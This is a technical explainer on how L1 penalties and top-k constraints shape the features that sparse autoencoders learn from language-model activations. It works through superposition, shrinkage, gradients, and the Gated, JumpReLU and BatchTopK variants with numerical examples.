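# L1 penalties and top-k constraints in sparse autoencoders, and how they shape what features are learned

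## Sparse autoencoders and the two ways of making them sparse

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It encodes each activation vector as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and decodes that list into an approximation of the vector. Researchers hope that each position in the list stands for one concept, such as French text or the name of a city, so that a person can see what the larger network represents on a given input.

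The reconstruction task alone doesn't keep most activations at zero, so training needs a separate rule. There are two basic ones. An L1 penalty increases the training loss in proportion to the total activation. A top-k constraint (written TopK in the literature) keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Studying a network one neuron at a time mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

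The usual explanation is superposition. On this view a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, which the field calls a feature, and it represents more features than the space has dimensions. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries, let $f_1, \dots, f_M$ be the strengths at which $M$ features are present on the current input, and let $w_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1. Then

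$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, w_i .$$

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so once $M$ exceeds $d$ some directions overlap. Projecting $x$ onto the direction of feature $i$, in order to read its strength, gives

$$w_i^\top x = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i^\top w_j)\, f_j .$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other active features, each of which adds to the reading in proportion to its overlap with feature $i$. No arrangement of the directions eliminates it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the classical bound that the sum of the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs is at least $M(M-d)/d$.

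An example from the same survey shows how a network can tolerate this. Three features lie in a plane at angles of 120 degrees, so each pair has an overlap of −1/2. If only the first is active, at strength $t$, the three projections are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, and recovery is exact. But if all three features are active at equal strength, their directions sum to zero. The activation is then the same as when none of them is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

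Superposition therefore helps only when few features are active at once. In a second example, two features share a single dimension with opposite signs, and each is active independently with probability $p$. A ReLU readout recovers each feature with an $R^2$ of $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is about 0.95 when $p$ is 5% and 0.99 when $p$ is 1%. The best linear readout has an $R^2$ of 0.5 no matter how rare the features are.

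Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress many features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU, and the networks stored the features in overlapping pairs, triangles and pentagons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the effect using a matrix of the overlaps between features. This matrix is nearly diagonal at low compression, but its off-diagonal entries become substantial as sparsity rises and the model packs more features into shared dimensions.

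How far this carries over to large models is less settled. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise to real networks, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because two perpendicular feature directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes make both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) also found polysemantic neurons in small models that had room to give every feature its own dimension. Some concepts may not be single directions either. Engels and colleagues found days and months laid out in circles within two-dimensional subspaces.

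The case for looking at directions instead of neurons holds despite these doubts, since a rotated representation is also unreadable neuron by neuron. Superposition affects how many directions to look for. Principal component analysis, the standard way of finding important directions in data, returns at most $d$ of them, which is too few if $M$ is larger than $d$. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that if superposition requires sparse features, one can search for more than $d$ directions such that a sum of only a few of them reproduces each activation vector.

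### The encoder, the decoder and the two objectives

The autoencoder that carries out this search has one hidden layer. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the version with an L1 penalty computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

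Here $x$ is the activation vector from the network under study and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. The vector $z$ holds the activations of the $n$ hidden units, or latents, and $n$ is the autoencoder's width. Each of the $n$ rows of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that one latent detects. Each of the $n$ columns of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, and together the columns form the dictionary. The encoder subtracts the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ and the decoder adds it back. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one bias per latent, which acts as a threshold. The quantity inside the brackets of the ReLU is the latent's pre-activation, its value before a rule is applied to determine whether it is active. If $a$ is the vector of pre-activations, the two rules are as follows.

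| | L1 penalty | Top-k constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Latent activations | $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ | $z = \mathrm{TopK}(a)$ |
| Training loss | $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ | $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ |
| What the researcher sets | the coefficient $\lambda$ | the number $k$ |
| Active latents per input | varies with the input | $k$ |

The first term of both losses is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the entries of $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The L1 norm $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the activations. TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues drop $b_{\text{enc}}$ in the TopK version, and their code also applies a ReLU to rule out negative activations. The ReLU rarely has any effect, because the $k$ largest values are almost always positive for reasonable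 $k$.

Suppose four latents have pre-activations of 5, 3, 2.9 and 0.1 on some input. A ReLU leaves all four active, and their L1 norm is 11. Over many training steps, the L1 penalty pushes the weights and biases towards values that give a smaller norm, and the pre-activation of a latent that contributes little to the reconstruction falls below zero. The penalty applies only during training, so the trained encoder is a plain ReLU layer in which each latent is on or off regardless of the others. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps the 5 and the 3 and discards the 2.9 and the 0.1, both during and after training. Whether a latent is active therefore depends on the other latents, and the same 2.9 would be kept on an input where the others were weaker.

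The quantity we want to limit is L0, the number of nonzero entries in $z$. A person who interprets an activation has to look at every active latent, whatever its size. The superposition picture also assumes that few features are present at a time, but not that they are weak. The L1 norm instead adds up the absolute values of the entries, so (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same L1 norm, although the first has one active latent and the second has four. If only one latent is active, doubling its value doubles the L1 norm but leaves L0 unchanged.

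L1 became the stand-in for L0, the number of active latents, because gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot work with a count. It adjusts each weight according to how the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Lowering an activation from 2.0 to 1.9 does not change the number of active latents, so, as Barez and colleagues explain, the derivative of L0 is zero almost everywhere and provides no signal for training. The L1 norm has a slope of 1 for every positive activation, however small, so the penalty keeps pushing weak activations down until they reach zero. A penalty on squared activations would weaken as an activation shrank, and would leave many latents slightly active. However, the L1 penalty also pushes down the activations of latents that should be active, making them too small, an effect called shrinkage.

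The L1 penalty can also be reduced without making the activations sparser. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers therefore usually fix the decoder columns at length 1. The top-k loss has no penalty on activation size, so the same rescaling would not lower it.

With an L1 penalty, researchers learn the average L0 only after training, so they have to try several values of $\lambda$ to reach the level they want. Top-k lets them set the level directly by choosing $k$, for which Barez and colleagues give a commonly reported range of 32 to 150. But a fixed $k$ allots the same number of latents to simple and complicated inputs. A variant called BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so that only the average number of active latents per input is fixed.

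### Where the two rules come from

Both rules predate their use on language models by years. Olshausen and Field (1996) learned sparse representations of natural images, and the learned components resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. In the same year, Robert Tibshirani introduced the lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem to find the activations for each input, which is too slow for the amount of data a language model produces. An autoencoder instead computes the activations in one pass through its encoder. Bricken and colleagues, and later Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also argued for a simple encoder because the network itself may be unable to use a representation that only an iterative solver can recover. Shi and colleagues note that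 this argument had not been tested empirically when Rajamanoharan and colleagues made it.

The top-k rule comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013). Earlier methods had combined several devices to obtain sparsity. Makhzani and Frey wanted to see what sparsity does by itself, not to make the features interpretable, so they took a linear autoencoder and kept only the k highest activities in the hidden layer. On two standard image datasets, MNIST and NORB, the resulting representations gave better classification than denoising autoencoders, networks trained with dropout and restricted Boltzmann machines.

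In 2023, two papers used sparse autoencoders with L1 penalties to interpret language models. Cunningham and colleagues trained them on language-model activations and reported latents that were more interpretable and more monosemantic than those of comparable methods. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, did the same for a one-layer transformer and reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI then brought back the k-sparse autoencoder and scaled it to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. Since then, the L1 version has served mainly as a baseline. Besides top-k and BatchTopK, researchers now use Gated autoencoders, which apply the L1 penalty only to the decision about whether a latent fires, and JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each latent.

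### What researchers measure

Researchers choose the width of an autoencoder, and it is a poor indicator of how many features the network has. Some latents may duplicate one another, and others may be dead, meaning that they have stopped activating on any input. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. An autoencoder that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, but two changes reduced the share to 7% in their largest autoencoder. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first detects the direction it writes, and they added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to predict what the live ones failed to reconstruct.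 If only one side of a comparison between L1 and top-k uses such measures, they may account for part of the difference.

The error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers divide its average by the average error of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation vector. This normalised squared error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a reconstruction only as accurate as the baseline.

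A small error can still fall on exactly the part of the activation that the network needs. Loss recovered tests for this. One runs the language model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and records how well it predicts the next token. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and $H_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero, then Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define loss recovered as

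$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} .$$

The score is 1 if the replacement does no harm and 0 if it is as bad as deleting the activation, but deletion is so destructive that poor reconstructions also score well. The 16-million-latent autoencoder of Gao and colleagues scores 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with that reconstruction inserted predicts text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Some researchers replace the activation with its mean instead of zero, and scores from the two methods are not comparable.

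Specialisation, or monosemanticity, is the degree to which a latent responds to one feature and writes only that feature's direction. None of the numbers above measures it. A latent's encoder row may pick up a second feature through interference, and its decoder column may blend several feature directions even when the latent fires on the right inputs. Experimenters can check the encoder and decoder directly in artificial data, because they chose the features. In a language model, nobody has a list of the true features, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

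Because no such list exists, researchers have relied heavily on the sparsity-reconstruction curve. They train several autoencoders with different values of $\lambda$ or $k$ and plot the reconstruction error of each against its L0. A method with a lower curve reconstructs better with the same number of active latents. The comparison is fair only between autoencoders of equal width, because a wider one has more directions to choose from and reaches a low error more easily. An L1 penalty does not hit a chosen L0 exactly, so researchers usually have to estimate its error there by interpolating between neighbouring runs.

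Karvonen and colleagues call a good curve necessary but not sufficient, and Gao and colleagues give an extreme case that shows why. An autoencoder of unlimited width with $k = 1$ could store a separate direction for every activation vector that ever occurs. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with one active latent, but contain no information about the features that make up the vectors. Real autoencoders are far from this limit, but they can still improve sparsity or reconstruction in ways that make their latents represent the features less faithfully. Under pressure to use few latents, a general latent may stop activating on cases that a more specific one covers (absorption), or one latent may mix in parts of correlated features because that lowers the error (hedging).

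Top-k may produce a lower curve than L1 for at least two reasons. The dictionaries may contain the same directions, with top-k setting the activations more accurately because nothing shrinks them. Or the two rules may produce different directions, in which case a researcher who switches from one to the other will find different concepts in the same network. The curve looks the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the rule changes only the accuracy of the reconstruction or also which features the autoencoder finds.

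## How each rule sets the activations, derived mathematically

In simple cases, we can calculate a sparsity rule's effect on the accuracy of the activations separately from its effect on the dictionary. We first hold the decoder columns fixed and find the best activations under each rule with a short minimisation. We then use the gradients to find how each rule affects the columns during training.

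### Shrinkage in a single latent

Take one latent whose decoder column $v$ has length 1, and set the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ to zero. Let $a = v^\top x$ be the projection of the input onto that column. This is also the latent's pre-activation if its encoder row equals $v$ and it has no bias. If the latent's activation is $z$, the reconstruction is $zv$, and the squared error is

$$\lVert x - zv \rVert_2^2 = (a - z)^2 + \lVert x \rVert_2^2 - a^2 .$$

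The last two terms do not depend on $z$. With an L1 penalty, the best activation is therefore the one that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ over $z \geq 0$. The derivative is $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, this value is negative and the minimum is at $z = 0$ instead. Together,

$$z = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2).$$

The formula, known as soft thresholding, sets a projection below $\lambda/2$ to zero and subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every larger one, which causes the shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single feature of strength 1 and $\lambda = 1$, for which the best activation is 1/2. An activation of 1 reconstructs the input perfectly but has a loss of 1, all from the penalty. Halving the activation adds 0.25 of error and removes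 0.5 of penalty, for a loss of 0.75.

Some shrinkage lowers the loss for any $\lambda$ above zero. Reducing $z$ by a small amount $\delta$ from its accurate value $a$ adds $\delta^2$ to the error but removes $\lambda\delta$ from the penalty, so the loss falls whenever $\delta < \lambda$. Top-k has no penalty, so the best value for a latent that stays active is $z = a$.

When several active latents have overlapping columns, setting the same derivative to zero shows that the remainder $x - \hat{x}$ has a projection of exactly $\lambda/2$ onto each active latent's column at the L1 optimum, compared with zero at the best values for a top-k selection. For two active latents whose columns overlap by $c$, the L1 penalty therefore shrinks each activation by $\lambda/(2(1+c))$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the shrinkage is 0.2 for an overlap of 0.5, 0.3 for perpendicular columns, and 0.6 for an overlap of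 −0.5.

These are the best activations for each input separately. A trained encoder has to compute them in one pass, and in general it can only approximate them. If the decoder columns are perpendicular, the encoder can match them exactly by using those columns as its rows and a bias of $-\lambda/2$.

### The two rules on the same inputs

Suppose three latents have perpendicular decoder columns and $\lambda$ is 0.6, so that the L1 rule subtracts 0.3 from each projection and sets negative results to zero. An input with projections (2.0, 0.9, 0.25) gets the activations (1.7, 0.6, 0), and the squared error is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.2425$. Top-k with $k = 2$ gives (2.0, 0.9, 0), with an error of $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. Both rules select the same two latents, so the difference in error comes entirely from shrinkage, which adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ for each active latent.

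L1 shrinks the strong activation by 15% and the weaker one by a third, so its reconstruction points in a slightly different direction from the top-k one. Multiplying all the activations by a common factor cannot fix this. Adding 0.3 back to each active latent would fix it here, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues raise the possibility that the penalty may also have led to worse encoder and decoder directions, which a correction after training would not fix.

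On an input with projections (2.0, 0.25, 0.1), L1 leaves one latent active, at 1.7, while top-k again keeps two, at 2.0 and 0.25. If the 0.25 comes from a weak feature, top-k represents something that L1 discards, but if it comes from interference, top-k activates a latent whose feature is absent.

An input with more active features shows the opposite problem. With projections (2.0, 1.5, 0.9), L1 keeps all three latents, at 1.7, 1.2 and 0.6, for an error of 0.27. Top-k has to drop the third, for an error of 0.81. Each rule uses six activations over the three inputs, for an average L0 of 2, but the total error is 0.675 under L1 and 0.8825 under top-k.

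That result depends on the inputs differing a lot in complexity. If every input resembled the first, top-k would have the lower error. L1 loses accuracy by shrinking activations and top-k by fixing their number, and the algebra doesn't determine which loss is larger in a language model. Gao and colleagues say that using exactly k latents for every token is probably suboptimal, and they would prefer to fix only the average number.

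### What the gradients do during training

The derivations so far treated the decoder columns as fixed. During training they change together with the encoder, and the two rules differ in which latents receive a gradient and which terms that gradient contains. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the residual, $a_i$ the pre-activation of latent $i$, and $v_i$ its decoder column. The derivatives of the two losses are as follows.

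| | Latent $i$ is active | Latent $i$ is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | $-2\,v_i^\top r + \lambda$ | 0 |
| Top-k constraint | $-2\,v_i^\top r$ | 0 |

Gradient descent moves each pre-activation in the direction opposite to its derivative. Under L1, the term $\lambda$ pushes every active latent down by the same amount, whether its activation is 0.1 or 10. The reconstruction term pushes the latent up while the residual $r$ has a positive component along the latent's direction $v_i$. The two balance when $v_i^\top r = \lambda/2$, which is the shrinkage condition from above. Top-k has only the reconstruction term, so its active latents balance at $v_i^\top r = 0$.

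The derivative for a decoder column is $-2 z_i r$ under both rules, so a column changes only on inputs where its latent is active. Under L1, every latent with a positive pre-activation is active, regardless of the others, while under top-k only the k selected latents are. In the earlier example, with pre-activations of 5, 3, 2.9 and 0.1 and $k = 2$, the third latent misses selection by 0.1 and gets no gradient on this input, even if it would have lowered the error more than the second one does. Gradient descent improves the second latent instead, which makes it more likely to rank high on similar inputs later. The latents therefore compete for k places, and a small early advantage can grow.

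Top-k training also ignores the effect of selection, because the loss jumps when one latent replaces another in the top k and the gradient does not include that jump. Gradient descent therefore lowers a selected latent's pre-activation only when a smaller contribution from that latent would improve the reconstruction, even if another latent would improve it more if selected instead.

Both rules can produce dead latents. With a top-k constraint, a latent that ranks below the top k on every input gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss. An L1 penalty can push a latent's pre-activation below zero on every input, and the ReLU then passes back no gradient.

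The rules can also favour different decoder columns. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and are both present at strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct the input with an L1 norm of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs it with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so an L1 penalty of any size favours the merged latent on such inputs. Under top-k, merging frees one of the k places for another latent, which lowers the error only if part of the input is still left to reconstruct. With $k = 2$ and no other features on the input, the separate and merged latents give the same loss.

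An L1 penalty always gives some incentive to merge features that occur together, while under top-k the incentive depends on k. The effect on training depends on how often the features also occur separately, because the merged latent alone cannot reconstruct either one accurately.

### Why the length of the decoder columns matters

The single-latent calculation shows what happens to the L1 penalty if the decoder columns are free to grow. If the column has length $c$, the latent contributes $y = cz$ along its direction, and the loss becomes $(a - y)^2 + (\lambda/c)\,y$, where $a$ is still the projection onto the direction of length 1. The best contribution is

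$$y = \max\big(0,\; a - \lambda/(2c)\big).$$

A column of length 10 thus reduces the effective penalty from 0.6 to 0.06 and the subtraction from 0.3 to 0.03. In the example above, the weak projections of 0.25 and 0.1 would then produce active latents. Training can keep lowering the loss by lengthening the columns, which gradually stops the penalty from producing sparsity.

Fixing every column at length 1 prevents this. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced, which uses the penalty $\lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert v_i \rVert_2$. Each term in the sum is the length of the vector that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction, so halving the activation and doubling the column leaves the penalty unchanged.

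Column lengths also matter for top-k, though for a different reason. Top-k selects latents by pre-activation, and doubling a latent's encoder row while halving its decoder column doubles its pre-activation without changing its contribution to the reconstruction. In the example with 5, 3, 2.9 and 0.1, this would raise the third latent's pre-activation to 5.8, so it would displace the second latent despite contributing no more than before. Ranking by pre-activation matches ranking by contribution only if the columns have equal lengths.

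### Interference and the choice of a threshold

The columns cannot all be perpendicular under superposition when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose feature A has an overlap of 0.15 with feature B, and a latent's encoder row points along A. On an input containing only B at strength 4, the latent's pre-activation is $0.15 \times 4 = 0.6$, although A is absent. On an input containing only A at strength 2, it is 2.0.

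A ReLU with no bias lets the false 0.6 through. A bias of −0.6 removes it but also reduces the true 2.0 to 1.4. Multiplying the result by 1.43 would restore the 2.0, but it would turn a true 1.0 into 0.57 and a true 4.0 into 4.86. A ReLU has a single adjustable point, which sets both the threshold for activating the latent and the zero point for measuring its strength. An activation function that sets everything up to a threshold slightly above 0.6 to zero, and leaves larger values unchanged, removes the false 0.6 and keeps the true 2.0.

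The L1 penalty does little to discourage the false activation. At $\lambda = 0.6$, it adds 0.36 to the loss for the false activation of 0.6 and 1.2 for the true activation of 2.0, so it penalizes the correct activation more than three times as heavily. An L0 penalty would add the same amount for both.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a noisier version of the dilemma in the Gated paper. A feature is present on half of all inputs. When it is absent, interference from many other features gives the projection a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When it is present, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation 0.5. A ReLU with its cutoff at 0 measures the feature correctly when it is present, but the latent also fires on half of the inputs without it. Moving the cutoff to 1 reduces those false activations to about 16% of the inputs without the feature and misses about 2% of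 the inputs with it. But the ReLU then measures strength from 1, so a typical value of 2 comes out as 1. With a separate threshold, the latent can fire only above 1 and still measure strength from 0. The paper offers this example as an untested aid to intuition. It also suggests that the dilemma may explain why the weak activations of L1-trained latents are often hard to interpret even when the strong ones are clear.

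A threshold does not remove interference from an active latent's pre-activation. If A is present at 2.0 and B at 4, the pre-activation is 2.6. The threshold leaves it at 2.6, while the bias of −0.6 happens to give the correct 2.0. Both methods lose a weak but genuine activation of 0.5. The encoder could eliminate the interference from B by making its row perpendicular to B. But a row with $d$ entries can be perpendicular to at most $d - 1$ independent directions, so it cannot avoid every other feature in a crowded space.

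Top-k also has a threshold, but it changes with the input. The false 0.6 is set to zero only if at least k other latents exceed it. Interference is therefore most likely to remain on simple inputs, where few real features are present to fill the k places. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders give each latent a threshold that is the same for all inputs.

### Gated autoencoders

The Gated autoencoder computes two quantities for each latent, one to decide whether it is active and one to set its size. Let $u_i$ be the encoder row of latent $i$. The gate value $g_i$ and the magnitude $m_i$ are

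$$g_i = u_i^\top (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_i, \qquad m_i = s_i\, u_i^\top (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + c_i ,$$

where $b_i$ and $c_i$ are separate biases and $s_i$ is a positive scale. The activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_i)$ if $g_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Because both quantities use the same row, the design adds only two parameters per latent to an ordinary autoencoder. It is equivalent to a single encoder with a threshold of $c_i - s_i b_i$ on the magnitude. For the interference example, $s_i = 1$, $c_i = 0$ and $b_i = -0.65$ give a threshold of 0.65. The false 0.6 has a gate value of −0.05 and stays off. The true 2.0 has a gate value of 1.35, so the latent is active, and its magnitude remains 2.0.

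Training the gate requires some care, because a decision between on and off has no useful slope. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate value, which does have one, and train with the loss

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(g) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(g)) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term is the error of the actual reconstruction, which uses the magnitudes. The third is the error of a second reconstruction, which uses the gate values as if they were activations. Without this term, the penalty would push the gate values down and nothing would push them up. The second reconstruction has shrinkage, but it is used only to train the gate. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its errors do not change the dictionary. The extra pass through the decoder adds about 50% to the compute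 for a training step.

The Gated design confines the direct effect of L1 to detection, but the penalty still has some influence on the feature directions that the autoencoder learns. The gate and the magnitude share the row $u_i$, so the L1 gradient reaches that row, and the row affects which inputs train the decoder column.

### JumpReLU and its stand-in gradient

A JumpReLU autoencoder drops L1 altogether. Each latent has its own positive threshold $\theta_i$, and its activation is $a_i$ if $a_i$ exceeds $\theta_i$ and 0 otherwise. The training loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

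$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0 .$$

The obstacle is the one that led researchers to L1 in the first place. If the threshold moves slightly, on almost every input no latent switches on or off, and the loss does not change. But the average over all inputs does change, because a few inputs have a pre-activation close to the threshold and cross it. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of that average. Let $\Delta_i$ be the mean increase in squared error from switching latent $i$ off, over inputs whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold, and let $p_i(\theta_i)$ be the density of pre-activations there. Then

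$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{\partial \theta_i} = (\Delta_i - \lambda)\, p_i(\theta_i) .$$

If a borderline activation of the latent lowers the error by less than $\lambda$ on average, the slope is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold. If it lowers the error by more, the threshold falls. False activations from interference reduce $\Delta_i$ and so raise the threshold. With perpendicular columns, switching off a latent at $\theta_i$ adds $\theta_i^2$ to the error, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. For $\lambda = 0.6$, the threshold is about 0.77, while the L1 cutoff at the same coefficient is 0.3.

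No training batch contains enough pre-activations exactly at the threshold to estimate this slope, so the method uses those within a narrow window around it. The forward pass uses the true step function. The backward pass replaces the step's derivative, which is zero almost everywhere, with $1/\varepsilon$ inside a window of width $\varepsilon$. This substitution is called a straight-through estimator. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that it gives the same result as estimating the slope of the average loss from the inputs in the window. A narrow window makes the estimate noisy because it contains few inputs, and a wide one makes it biased. They chose $\varepsilon = 0.001$ for activations scaled to a mean square of 1.

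In this scheme, the L0 penalty acts only on the thresholds. The encoder rows, biases and decoder columns receive gradients only from the reconstruction error, and the paper notes that the same is true of top-k. An L1 penalty also sends gradients to the encoder weights. Unlike top-k latents, JumpReLU latents do not compete for a limited number of places. A latent with a pre-activation of 2.9 and a threshold of 0.65 is active and receives a gradient no matter how many others are stronger.

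### BatchTopK

BatchTopK keeps the $Nk$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $N$ inputs and sets the rest to zero. In the earlier example, with three inputs and an average of two active latents per input, it keeps the six largest of the nine pre-activations.

| Projections | L1, $\lambda = 0.6$ | Top-k, $k = 2$ | BatchTopK, average of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 0.9, 0.25) | (1.7, 0.6, 0) | (2.0, 0.9, 0) | (2.0, 0.9, 0) |
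| (2.0, 0.25, 0.1) | (1.7, 0, 0) | (2.0, 0.25, 0) | (2.0, 0, 0) |
| (2.0, 1.5, 0.9) | (1.7, 1.2, 0.6) | (2.0, 1.5, 0) | (2.0, 1.5, 0.9) |
| Total squared error | 0.675 | 0.8825 | 0.135 |

BatchTopK selects the same latents as L1 but sets them to their full values. L1 shrinks six activations, each adding 0.09 to its error, which accounts for the 0.54 difference between the two errors. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.77 gives the same activations as BatchTopK on all three inputs. This example favours BatchTopK because the perpendicular columns prevent interference and a strong activation should always be kept.

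The selection makes the activations for one input depend on the rest of the batch. If a simple input with projections (2.0, 0.1, 0.1) replaced the third one, the six largest values would include both of the 0.25s, and the same first input would have three active latents instead of two. To avoid this at inference, the autoencoder uses a fixed threshold chosen to give about the same average L0. In the original batch, any threshold between 0.25 and 0.9 would reproduce the selection. The autoencoder then works like a JumpReLU one, except that all latents share a single threshold, which is not learned by gradient descent.

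Replacing a ranking with a threshold can worsen reconstruction. Gao and colleagues tried it on autoencoders they had trained with ordinary top-k. The threshold reconstructed as well as top-k when the average L0 was below the k used in training, but worse when it was above.

### Activation functions as solutions of small problems

The activation functions above have a common derivation, which Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, take from classical sparse coding. Sparse coding looks for the code $z$ that minimises

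$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - (W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where $R$ is a measure of how far the code is from sparse. The proximal gradient method solves this by repeating two operations. It takes a gradient step on the squared error, which gives a vector $u$, and then replaces $u$ with the vector that best trades closeness to $u$ against sparsity:

$$\mathrm{prox}_{\lambda R}(u) = \arg\min_{z}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - u \rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(z) .$$

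This second operation is the proximal operator of $\lambda R$. If the method starts from $z = 0$ with a step size of 1, the first gradient step gives $u = W_{\text{dec}}^\top (x - b_{\text{pre}})$, the dot product of $x - b_{\text{pre}}$ with each decoder column. Replacing $W_{\text{dec}}^\top$ and the offset with a trainable encoder matrix and bias turns this first iteration into a sparse autoencoder's encoder, with the proximal operator as its activation function.

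Zhu and colleagues then derive the operator for three choices of $R$, all of which also forbid negative activations. If $R$ is the L1 norm, the operator is $\max(0, u_i - \lambda)$. This is the soft threshold again, with $\lambda$ subtracted instead of $\lambda/2$ only because the squared error has a factor of ½ in front. If $R$ is L0, keeping a value adds $\lambda$ to the objective and dropping it adds $u_i^2/2$, so the operator keeps values above $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ unchanged, as a JumpReLU does. If $R$ is zero for codes with at most k active latents and infinite for all others, the operator is TopK.

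The derivation assumes that one round is enough, which is true when the columns are perpendicular and have length 1, because the first round then gives the exact solution. When columns overlap, later rounds subtract what the active latents already reconstruct. In the interference example, with only B present and no penalty, the first round gives 4 for B and a false 0.6 for A. The residual is then −0.6 along A, so the second round returns A to 0. A one-pass encoder can't make this correction, so it needs a threshold or a tilted encoder row to deal with the error.

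Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the L1 operator $\max(0, u_i - \lambda)$ becomes the plain ReLU of a standard autoencoder only as $\lambda$ tends to 0, where it no longer favours sparse codes. They take this as a principled explanation of why JumpReLU and TopK, which correspond to a penalty that does not vanish, perform better, but I am wary of that inference.

Although $\lambda$ vanishes from the activation function, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty still has $\lambda$ in its training loss, and its encoder can learn a negative bias that does the subtracting, as noted in the appendix of *AbsTopK*. L1 has most of its effect through the loss.

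All three choices of $R$ forbid negative activations, so a direction with two meaningful ends, such as male and female, needs two latents. Zhu and colleagues remove this restriction to obtain AbsTopK, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values. One latent can then be positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Switching between L1 and ordinary top-k does not affect whether opposite concepts share a latent, because both keep the sign restriction.

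### Sparsity rules as assumptions about the data

A second general account interprets the training loss in terms of probability. Suppose an activation vector is the decoder's output for a sparse code, plus normally distributed noise. The most probable code for that vector minimises the squared error plus a penalty that is larger for codes that were less probable beforehand. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses this to translate each sparsity rule into a prior, the distribution of codes assumed before seeing the data.

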